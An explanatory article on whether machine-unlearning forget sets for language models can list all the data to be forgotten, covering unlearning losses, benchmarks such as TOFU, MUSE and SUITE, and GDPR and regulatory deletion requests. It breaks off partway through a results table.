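# Can unlearning datasets list all the data a language model must forget?

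## What a forget set is and what a complete one would contain

Machine unlearning studies how to remove the effect of chosen data from a machine-learning model after training. Privacy law first motivated the field. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company delete their personal data, and researchers wanted to know what a company should do if it had already trained a model on those data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, gave researchers more reasons to pursue unlearning, because their training data include private details, copyrighted books and material that could help someone build a weapon. Nearly every unlearning method for these models needs a list of examples to forget. Whether that list can ever be complete depends on how a model stores what it learned and on what people mean by "all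 the data".

### What training leaves in a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts while the model runs through a corpus, the whole collection of training documents. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes small, as

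$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. An algorithm called gradient descent computes, for each weight, which way a small change would lower the loss on the current batch of text, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. After that the text plays no further part. It leaves behind a small shift in a very large number of weights, and later batches shift the same weights again.

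A fact therefore has no single location in the model. If a thousand documents mention that a certain town has a castle, each one shifts the weights towards predicting "castle" in that context, and the same shifts also carry information about grammar, towns and the style of tourist brochures. Si and colleagues do describe one method, called DEPN, that tries to locate private details. It looks for the neurons (single computing units) most responsible for predicting a detail such as an identity number and sets their activity to zero. Its developers assumed that private details correlate strongly with particular neurons, and they worked with BERT, a small model by present standards. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes knowledge as lying in overlapping subspaces of a model's internal representations, which would explain why an edit aimed at one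 topic can damage another.

Deleting a file from the corpus doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a database, where an operator can find an entry and erase it. Nobody can do the same with a training example inside the weights, so "removal" normally means training a new model on a corpus that lacks the example. They add that retraining removes only observed information, which is explicitly present in the deleted data. The new model may keep latent information, the patterns that training draws from many examples together. For example, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data, and the new model could still draw something very like him.

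### Requests, lists and guarantees

A removal request is what somebody asks to have removed, such as a person's details, a song or a field of knowledge. An algorithm cannot act on the request directly, so a curator has to turn it into a forget set, the examples that an unlearning method receives as the material to forget. The curator may be a keyword search, a human reader or another model. The method usually also receives a retain set, which contains examples meant to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge and abilities. Collateral loss is damage to anything that nobody asked to remove.

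Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning formally. Let $D$ be the training data, $F \subseteq D$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ everything else. Training involves chance, such as in the starting weights and the order of the documents, so one corpus can yield many slightly different models. Exact unlearning produces models with the same probability distribution as training from scratch on $R$. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be within a tolerance $\tau$ of each other, under a stated measure of distance. Most work on language models uses "unlearning" more loosely, for any change to the trained model's weights that imitates retraining or suppresses the target, and does not prove that the result meets any tolerance.

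Retraining a large model for each request takes too much compute to be routine. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes an exact scheme called SISA that needs less. It splits the corpus into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only the model whose part held the document. This fits badly with the practice of training one very large model on everything. Liu also points out that finding what to remove can take a great deal of work, such as locating every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens, and no retraining scheme avoids that work. "Exact" describes how faithfully a procedure removes $F$, so if $F$ omits half of the relevant documents, exact unlearning leaves the influence of that half in place.

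Practical forget and retain sets are often quite unlike $F$ and $R$. For its experiments on hazardous knowledge, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a collection of specialist papers and documents as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Together, these are a tiny part of any large model's training data.

### What the methods do with the list

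Most methods adjust the trained model by minimising a sum of two terms. In the notation of Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, slightly adapted, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\,[\ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the response to it, $\ell_f$ the forget loss, $\ell_r$ the retain loss, and $\lambda \ge 0$ the weight on the second term. The retain loss is commonly the ordinary training loss. The methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$.

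Gradient ascent simply turns training round. Writing $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the response, it sets

$$\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

so that minimising the loss makes the forgotten response less and less likely. The hope, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, put it, is that climbing the loss on $F$ roughly reverts the earlier descent. The trouble is that the logarithm has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show on a simple classifier that each step keeps pushing with constant force even after the model has stopped giving the forgotten answer. In their language-model experiments the model soon produced gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

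Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from methods that train models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected ones. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before unlearning and $\beta > 0$ for a setting chosen by the user, the loss is

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

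This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which shrinks as the model forgets. With $\beta = 1$, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the response has a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.02 when it has a hundredth. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

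Fan and colleagues object to the comparison with the old model. An example that the old model knew well needs more forgetting than one it barely knew, and NPO does not allocate its effort accordingly. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the length $|y|$ of the response:

$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

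with a margin $\gamma$ that they normally set to zero. They compared the methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, by testing whether the unlearned model differs detectably from a retrained one (a score of 1 means that the test sees no difference). SimNPO scored 0.99 and NPO 0.79, while gradient ascent stayed below 0.01 and destroyed the model's general usefulness. When Fan and colleagues split the forget set by length of response, NPO reached 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter. A place on the list therefore does not secure equal treatment, even before anyone asks what the list omits.

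Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes at one chosen layer when it processes $x$, and $M_{\theta_0}(x)$ the same activations in the original model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, give the two losses, each averaged over its own set, as

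$$\ell_f = \lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \ell_r = \lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is random and stays fixed. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies a unit vector with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $c$ sets its size. RMU pushes the activations for forget texts towards a meaningless point and keeps the activations for retain texts where they were. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that this makes the model less confident in its next tokens, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

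Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *UNDIAL* that both gradient ascent and NPO eventually ruin a model if training continues, because neither has a target to converge on. UNDIAL takes the original model's scores for the next token and lowers the score of the token to be forgotten by a fixed amount. It then trains the model to reproduce the resulting probabilities, which stay the same throughout, so training converges.

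All these forget losses are averages over $F$. A relevant text outside $F$ contributes nothing to them, so any effect they have on it must spread from the texts in $F$. If a developer follows the formal definition literally and draws the retain set from everything outside $F$, some of the documents the curator missed will end up in the retain set, and the second term will train the model to keep them.

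### Four meanings of "all the data"

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to make a model forget one of its investigations. The narrowest forget set contains the documents named in the request, which in this case are the articles at the web addresses the newspaper supplies.

A wider list adds copies and near-copies, such as syndicated reprints, archived pages and versions with a new headline. A program can look for these by comparing n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words), though someone must decide how long a shared run must be to count as a match. Liu calls removing protected content from a training corpus a hard de-duplication problem, and doubts that the newspaper could list all the quotations and adaptations of its own articles.

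A complete forget set would also contain every text that states the same information in different words, such as rival papers' reports, encyclopedia entries and a reader's summary on a forum. Liu's example is the sentence "Biden is the US president", which news articles, books, private messages and his own essay all contain in some form. N-grams are little help in finding such texts, because two texts can state the same fact without sharing a phrase. The corpus footprint of an output, meaning all the documents and passages in the training data that may support it, can be far larger than the set of copies.

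The widest list contains every text from which the information can be inferred. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Anyone who knows that the tower is in Paris could infer the forgotten fact from that statement. A document on this list need not state the fact itself, and whether it belongs there depends on what else the model has learned.

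Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, draw a related line between a real and an ideal forget set. The real set consists of passages in the corpus. For a domain such as Harry Potter it is every passage that belongs to the domain, and for a single statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old", every passage identical with it. The ideal set adds whatever carries the same information, by which they mean paraphrases and logical entailments:

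$$F_{\text{ideal}} = F_{\text{real}} \,\cup\, \{\,x' \notin D : x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in F_{\text{real}}\,\}.$$

Applied literally to a single statement, the formula leaves out paraphrases that occur in the corpus, because they are neither identical to the statement nor outside $D$. Their explanation shows that they want to include paraphrases whether or not the corpus contains them. Treating entailments as equivalents is also somewhat inaccurate. That Ron is 16 entails that he is a teenager, but a model that retains only the second fact cannot give his age. Conversely, a text that gives his birthday as 1 March 1980 and another that sets a scene in April 1996 together reveal his age, though neither follows from the statement to be forgotten.

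The distinction matters most for approximate methods. Retraining can leave out only what the corpus contains, so adding sentences from outside the corpus to the list doesn't change the retrained model. Gradient ascent or RMU can use such sentences like any others, and a tester can use them as questions. But a fact can be phrased in unlimited ways, so nobody can write out the ideal set. Xu and colleagues use a synthetic approximation instead.

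### Recall and precision

Two fractions measure how good a list is. Let $T$ be the set of documents that ought to be on it. Recall is the share of $T$ that the list contains, and precision is the share of the list that belongs to $T$:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap T|}{|F|}.$$

If 200 documents in a corpus contain the information and 90 of the 120 entries on the curator's list are correct, recall is 90/200, or 45%, and precision is 90/120, or 75%. The 110 missing documents keep whatever influence they had on the model, unless forgetting spreads to them, and the 30 wrong entries can cause collateral loss. In work on corrupted training data, recall is called the identified fraction.

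Recall is harder to estimate than precision. Estimating precision requires reading the 120 entries, but estimating recall requires knowing about the 110 documents that the search missed, and outsiders usually cannot open the corpus. Recall also depends on which meaning of "all the data" defines $T$. If the newspaper named 60 articles and all of them are among the 90 right entries, the list's recall is 100% measured against the request but 45% measured against the information.

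### Which list each aim calls for

If the aim is to remove the influence of particular data, because a licence has lapsed or a person has withdrawn consent, the forget set must contain the named documents and normally their copies too, since a model can learn the same words from a reprint left in the corpus. It should not contain independent reports of the same facts, because a model retrained without the data may still answer questions about those facts, and this aim allows that. Fan and colleagues tested models on questions about a set of news articles. The original model scored 63, a model retrained without the articles scored 33, and one treated with gradient ascent scored 0. By the standard of retraining, 0 is a worse result than NPO's 57 or SimNPO's 45, because both are closer to 33. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trained a model on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics.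 The solutions can be listed exactly, but a model that merely refuses the listed questions may still have the general skill it gained from the solutions.

Suppressing an output calls for a different list. If the complaint concerns word-for-word reproduction, the list needs only copies of the passage, and the developer can check whether the passage is still extractable, meaning that the model, given its beginning, continues it verbatim with at least a set probability. If the complaint concerns a fact, the list has to cover every statement of it, including paraphrases that the corpus never contained, because users may ask for it in any wording. Researchers disagree about which methods count as suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, counts gradient ascent among the methods intended for removal because it changes the weights, whereas Yoon and colleagues class it and NPO as suppression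 because neither is guaranteed to match retraining. The second view seems better founded, since gradient ascent ended far from the retrained model in Fan and colleagues' tests. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also supports it, with an information-theoretic argument that a model's outputs can reveal almost nothing about a fact while its hidden representations still encode it.

Removing a capability calls for the widest list, containing every text from which the model could work out the dangerous knowledge, including general textbooks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, accepts that nobody will compile such a list and aims at "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". It also warns that specifying the distribution wrongly means deleting too little or too much, which amounts to low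 recall or low precision. Yoon and colleagues would not call this unlearning, since somebody first has to decide whether the model should lose only instructions for weapons or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry, and inspecting the corpus cannot settle that. A developer who has decided still has only a sample to train on, and depends on the forgetting to spread to the rest of the distribution.

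## Benchmarks whose authors wrote the data to be forgotten

Researchers can list all the data to be forgotten, without searching for every relevant document, if they invent the facts themselves. Nobody else has written about an invented person, so the list only has to include what the researchers wrote. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark of this kind, a standard test for comparing unlearning methods. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

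### How TOFU works

Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, or 4,000 pairs in all. Each prompt specified details such as the author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations. In an earlier trial without these details, GPT-4 had given most authors a birth year between 1970 and 1980 and often used words like "echoes" and "tides" in their book titles. Such patterns come from GPT-4's training data, which may overlap with the tested model's, and Maini and colleagues wanted the 4,000 pairs to be the only source of information about the fictitious authors.

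They then fine-tuned two existing models, training them a little further on the small dataset of 4,000 pairs. To check that the models had learned the material, they used ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the right answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order. The score of one model, Llama-2-7B, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The model couldn't have known anything about these authors before fine-tuning, but it still scored well above zero because a wrong answer can share many words with the right one.

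The forget set contains every pair about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs), and the retain set contains the rest. Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned fresh copies of the models on the retain set alone. Each copy, called a retain model, serves as a reference because it was never trained on the forget set. Making one takes little compute, since they repeat only the fine-tuning and not the pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large general corpus.

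The forget-quality test compares the unlearned model with the retain model. For each question $q$ in the forget set, GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and a set $A$ of five wrong answers in the same form. Carmen Montenegro, for example, writes historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers gives her genre as romance. The truth ratio is

$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

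where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The exponents adjust for the number of tokens, so that a long answer doesn't score lower merely for being long. If the adjusted probability is 0.6 for the right answer and averages 0.12 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.2. A model with no idea would rate them about equally and have a ratio near 1. The test uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

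Each model now has one truth ratio per question. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the two sets of ratios, plots for each model the share of questions with a ratio below any given value, and finds the largest vertical gap $D$ between the two curves. With $n$ questions for each model, the formula that Maini and colleagues use gives

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2},$$

with a ceiling of 1. This p-value is the forget quality. Roughly, it is the chance of seeing so large a gap if the two models' ratios really followed the same distribution. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable difference. The test becomes stricter as the list grows. A gap of 0.2 gives a comfortable 0.40 when the forget set covers two authors, but about 0.0000002 when it covers twenty, so forget-quality scores from different splits aren't comparable.

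Maini and colleagues warn that a model reduced to gibberish can pass the test, since it may give right and wrong answers equally low probability. They therefore also report model utility, which combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, and falls close to zero if any one score does. None of the four simple methods they tried passed the test on the smallest forget set, but *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) soon reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the same split.

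TOFU's list has 100% recall, whether one counts the original documents, their copies or every text that states the same facts. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, and a short list might be nearly complete for such a person. It's harder to guarantee that no other text helps a model infer the facts.

### Real texts and open corpora

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MUSE* to be closer to the requests that companies actually receive. For the news set, they randomly divided BBC articles from after August 2023 into articles to forget, articles to retain and articles that the model never sees. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which is older than those articles. For a second set, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels, so they chose a base model whose pretraining data don't include them. In both cases they know exactly which documents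 they added and can train a reference model without them.

Benchmark builders know much less about where else the information in the forget set occurs. A random split can put one report of an event in the forget set and another in the retain set. The retain set for the Harry Potter novels consists of fan wiki pages that describe the same characters and spells, so a model that has never trained on the novels can still learn a good deal about them. Its pretraining data may also have contained reviews and plot summaries. The forget set includes the full text of the novels but, by design, leaves out other texts that contain the same information.

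The scores don't show how much this matters. On questions about the novels, the reference model scored 28.9, against 59.4 for the model trained on everything, and the gap for the news articles was about as large. The score measures overlap in wording as well as knowledge, so the reference model's 28.9 doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge from other sources. Llama-2-7B, for example, scored 0.36 on TOFU's authors before it was trained on any text about them.

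MUSE enlarged its news forget set from 0.8 million tokens to 3.3 million, and performance on the retained articles was worst at the largest size. A curator who adds documents to raise recall should therefore expect worse performance on retained data, at least with the variants of gradient ascent and NPO that MUSE tested.

In both benchmarks, the model learns the material in a short final round of training, whereas most of what people want removed from models was learned during pretraining, mixed with other data. *Hubble* (2025) describes models whose developers inserted known texts during pretraining. The models have 1 or 8 billion weights and were trained on up to 500 billion tokens. The developers have published all the data, so anyone can search for further copies of an inserted text, which outsiders can't do for Llama-2. But to list all the data to be forgotten, someone would still have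 to find every restatement of that text among those 500 billion tokens.

### When the list is too tidy

A test can be too easy if it lists all the data to be forgotten and separates it clearly from the data to be kept. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, together featured in 31%. When the questions are separate, a method can succeed by distinguishing the two kinds, without removing any knowledge.

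Thaker and colleagues tested a filter that does no unlearning and leaves the model unchanged. It searches each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. It let every retain question through and caught every forget question in the two smaller splits. In the largest split it caught 99.7%, missing one pair that contains only an author's surname. A fixed apology doesn't match how a retrained model behaves, as Thaker and colleagues acknowledge, but the filter shows how much of the task a complete list of names can solve.

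They also put two questions into one prompt, one about Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should have forgotten, and one about Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember. A retrained model named Ampomah correctly and made something up about Abilov. A model that had learned to answer forget questions with some version of "I don't know" refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forget questions, mistook the whole prompt for a harmless one and named both authors. Over the full set of paired questions, the last two methods more often refused both questions than answered both, so their scores on the retained authors fell well below their scores on single questions. Gradient ascent, which usually looks weaker, held steady, though its scores were lower to begin with.

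These prompts are ordinary questions. Working out which of two writers is older, for example, requires a fact about each. Thaker and colleagues add that if the answer to a retain question depends on forgotten data, successful unlearning should lower the retain score, so a benchmark that always counts a lower score as damage penalises the right behaviour. This problem rarely arises with the fictional writers in TOFU because they are unrelated to one another, but real facts are usually more connected.

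### Many questions about one fact

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses real facts that models already know from pretraining. Its benchmark, SUITE, lists 25 facts on each of four subjects: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The list is complete because the researchers decided what belongs on it, although nobody knows which pretraining documents state those facts. They don't attempt a full list of what the model should retain, which is everything else it knows.

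Three kinds of question test each fact. A direct question names the subject ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"). A reverse question gives the answer and asks for the subject ("Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"). An indirect question refers to the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it. The retain questions range from other facts about the same shuttle to general knowledge, and include questions that only sound related, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor.

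Peleg and colleagues ran each method on a small Llama model with two versions of the Challenger disaster data, both covering the same 25 facts. The narrow version imitates an earlier dataset and has only direct forget questions. The full version adds reverse questions and a more varied retain set. Neither contains indirect questions. The table gives the percentage of facts the model still revealed. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and PDU treats forgetting as constrained optimisation. JensUn trains the model to refuse, as does JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed from it.

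| Method | Narrow data, direct questions | Narrow data, all questions | Full data, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 |

After RMU with the narrow data, the model revealed only one of the 25 facts when asked directly, but it revealed each of them under at least one other question. The list included every fact but lacked enough ways of asking about them. Adding more ways of asking helped NPO a great deal but did not help RMU. The narrow data also caused heavy collateral loss, with accuracy on other facts about the shuttle falling from 44% to 16% or less under every method.

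These figures come from one subject and one model, and the full version also changed the retain set, so the difference can't be attributed to the added questions alone. The reverse questions can also overstate leakage. The answer to many of them is "Challenger", which a model that had forgotten the figure of 73 seconds could still guess from the words "space shuttle broke apart". Without the reverse questions, the results with the narrow data are far less alarming for NPO (28%) and PDU (24%), but RMU's is still 80%. Peleg and colleagues don't claim to have covered every way of asking, and say that SUITE may have blind spots.

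### Whether the tests prove failure

Studies up to 2026 find that a model can get good unlearning scores on the listed items and still retain knowledge that somebody can recover. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compares twelve methods and also concludes that multiple-choice tests often overstate success.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on TOFU, argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the evidence of failure has problems too. A test can give the model information, so a right answer may come from the test rather than from knowledge that unlearning left behind. The result can also depend on the question format. A model may seem to know something when the question is multiple-choice but not when it has to write out the answer. In their view, current tests may both overstate and understate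 how well unlearning works.

In an experiment relevant to TOFU's complete list, they trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered, rose significantly. That shouldn't happen if the biographies are independent. Perhaps the biographies all share patterns from GPT-4 despite the precautions, or perhaps practice with such questions makes the wrong options easier to spot. Either way, the texts outside the forget set seem to help a model answer questions about the authors inside it. TOFU's comparison partly allows for this, because the retain model was also trained on those other biographies and can make the same inferences.

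The objection is weaker against SUITE, where the testers question the model without training it further. But it does apply to the reverse questions, which contain the detail the model was supposed to forget.

### What a planted list can establish

If a model still names the parents of one of TOFU's forgotten authors, the cause can't be a document that the curator overlooked, because no such document exists. Researchers can also compare the model with the retain model, which shows how a model behaves without knowledge of that author, to tell whether a method has done too little or too much. A failure on TOFU is therefore strong evidence against a method, provided that the test didn't supply the answer. For most real requests, researchers can't rule out overlooked documents and have no retain model for comparison.

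Success is weaker evidence, because the method only had to work on short, uniform texts that the model learned at the very end of its training, and it was given all of them. Maini and colleagues divide real unlearning into two tasks, finding the forget set and then running an effective method on it, and they say that TOFU addresses only the second. Even a perfect score doesn't measure how much of a real person's data a curator would find, or whether forgetting would spread to the data the curator missed. Researchers can at least study this spread with invented authors by deliberately leaving some of an author's facts out of the forget set.

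## A person who asks to be forgotten

A real person who asks a company to make its model forget them knows their own address, employer and medical history, but doesn't know which of these details the model has learned and can't search its training data. The company can search the data but may be unable to tell which documents are about this person and which are about someone else with the same name. Neither has a full record of what the model was taught, as the researchers who built TOFU did.

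### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) lets a person require a "controller" to erase their data "without undue delay". A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. At least one of six grounds must apply, such as that the person has withdrawn consent or the organisation has processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, public health, scientific research and legal claims.

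Article 17 requires the organisation to erase the data and doesn't require the person to find it, so the organisation has to do the search. It may ask the person for proof of identity. If it has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. Article 17 doesn't mention machine learning, so it doesn't settle whether a model's weights contain personal data.

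The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that somebody could extract data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. If a model passes, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. The test therefore concerns the data people can get out of a model rather than the training documents listed in a forget set.

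The Board lists unlearning among the optional measures that can help a company justify its use of personal data. For example, a company could let people report outputs that reproduce their data and explain how they obtained them, so that the company can reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques. A forget set built from such reports would contain only the leaks that somebody noticed. Regulators can also order a company to erase data that it processed unlawfully, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

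The rules on anonymity may still change. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), the Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 treat the same information as personal data for an organisation that can identify the people it describes and as anonymous for one that can't. The consultation runs until 30 October 2026.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators examined how OpenAI handles deletion requests, as part of an investigation under Canadian law into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the inquiry began. According to the Office's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told the regulators that "untraining" a model so that it no longer uses particular personal information is not currently feasible. Instead, OpenAI puts the person's verified details on a blocklist, which keeps them out of ChatGPT's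 answers, and filters them out of the data for future models. Like the name filter that Thaker and colleagues tried on TOFU, the blocklist leaves the model itself unchanged.

The regulators found that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate ways to access, correct and delete their information. Engadget reported in *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* that OpenAI has since retired the older models and now uses a tool to mask details such as names and phone numbers in its training data. Masking keeps those details out of later models but doesn't remove them from a model that has already learned them.

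### Why a name is a poor search key

OpenAI acts on a deletion request only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, such verification is often impossible. If the requester has a common name, and no email address or telephone number links a document to them, OpenAI will say only whether the name appears in its training data.

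Suppose a teacher called Emma Clark asks a developer to make its model forget her. Her name appears on 1,000 pages in the corpus, but only 50 of them are about her, so a search for the name has a precision of 5%. When the curator adds her school's name to the search, it returns 25 pages, 20 of them about her, and precision rises to 80%. But the narrower search misses the other 30 pages about her because they don't mention the school.

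Neither search finds the pages that call her Ms Clark, Em or a username, or that use a surname she has since changed. The most sensitive sentence in a news report may refer to her only by a pronoun, as in "She has since been treated for depression". If the curator lists individual passages, a name search will miss that sentence. If the curator lists whole documents, the forget set will include it, along with everything those documents contain about other people and subjects. A text can also identify somebody by description alone. To answer one question in TOFU, a model must give the full name of an author born in Tehran on 26 November 1972.

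Better software could sometimes work out from context whom "she" or "Em" refers to. But the developer would still have only a list of documents about Emma Clark, and a model doesn't learn every detail in every document it trains on.

### A request that covers half of what the model knows

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, study the gap between what a person asks a model to forget and what the model has learned. They call it forget-set misalignment. To measure its effects, they chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors and took 15 of the 20 question-and-answer pairs about each one. They split the 15 facts into three groups of five:

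- $A$: the model learned these facts, and the request includes them.
- $B$: the model learned these facts, but the request omits them.
- $N$: the model never learned these facts, but the request includes them.

They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on groups $A$ and $B$ and on all 20 pairs about each of the other 180 authors, who make up the retain set $R$. They did not train it on group $N$.

Some calculus predicts how unlearning one group affects another. Let $L_S(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on a set $S$, and let $g_S$ be its gradient, which has one entry for each weight and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights to

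$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F.$$

If the step is small, the loss on $S$ changes by roughly the change in each weight multiplied by the slope for that weight, added up over all the weights:

$$L_S(\theta') - L_S(\theta) \;\approx\; \sum_k (\eta\, g_{F,k})\, g_{S,k} \;=\; \eta\,\langle g_F, g_S\rangle.$$

The sum in the last expression is the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, the step size is 0.01 and $g_F = (3, 1)$. If $g_S = (2, 0)$, the inner product is 6 and the loss on $S$ rises by 0.06. If $g_S = (1, -3)$, the inner product is 0, so the step changes both weights but has no first-order effect on the loss on $S$. Forgetting spreads from $F$ to $S$ only if their gradients point in broadly the same direction. The approximation holds only for a single small step, so Kim and colleagues recalculated the inner products at every step and measured the model's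 answers separately.

Gradient ascent tends to damage a model generally, so a higher loss on the omitted facts doesn't by itself show that forgetting has spread to them. Kim and colleagues therefore subtract the rise in loss on the retain set. With only group $A$ in the request, they define the entity generalization effect as

$$E_{\text{eg}} = \Delta L_B - \Delta L_R \;\approx\; \eta\,\big(\langle g_A, g_B\rangle - \langle g_A, g_R\rangle\big),$$

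where $\Delta L$ is the change in loss. A positive value means that the omitted facts about an author are fading faster than facts about unrelated authors. A value of zero means that belonging to the same person makes no difference. They calculate the same quantity for the requested facts by putting $\Delta L_A$ in place of $\Delta L_B$.

During unlearning, the effect on the requested facts rose sharply while $E_{\text{eg}}$ stayed near zero. The model's answers followed the same pattern. The table gives the average probability of the right answer before unlearning and after 60 steps. The third column is for a request with only group $A$, and the last is for a request that also includes group $N$.

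| Facts | Before | Request: $A$ | Request: $A$ and $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested ($A$) | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted ($B$) | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors ($R$) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

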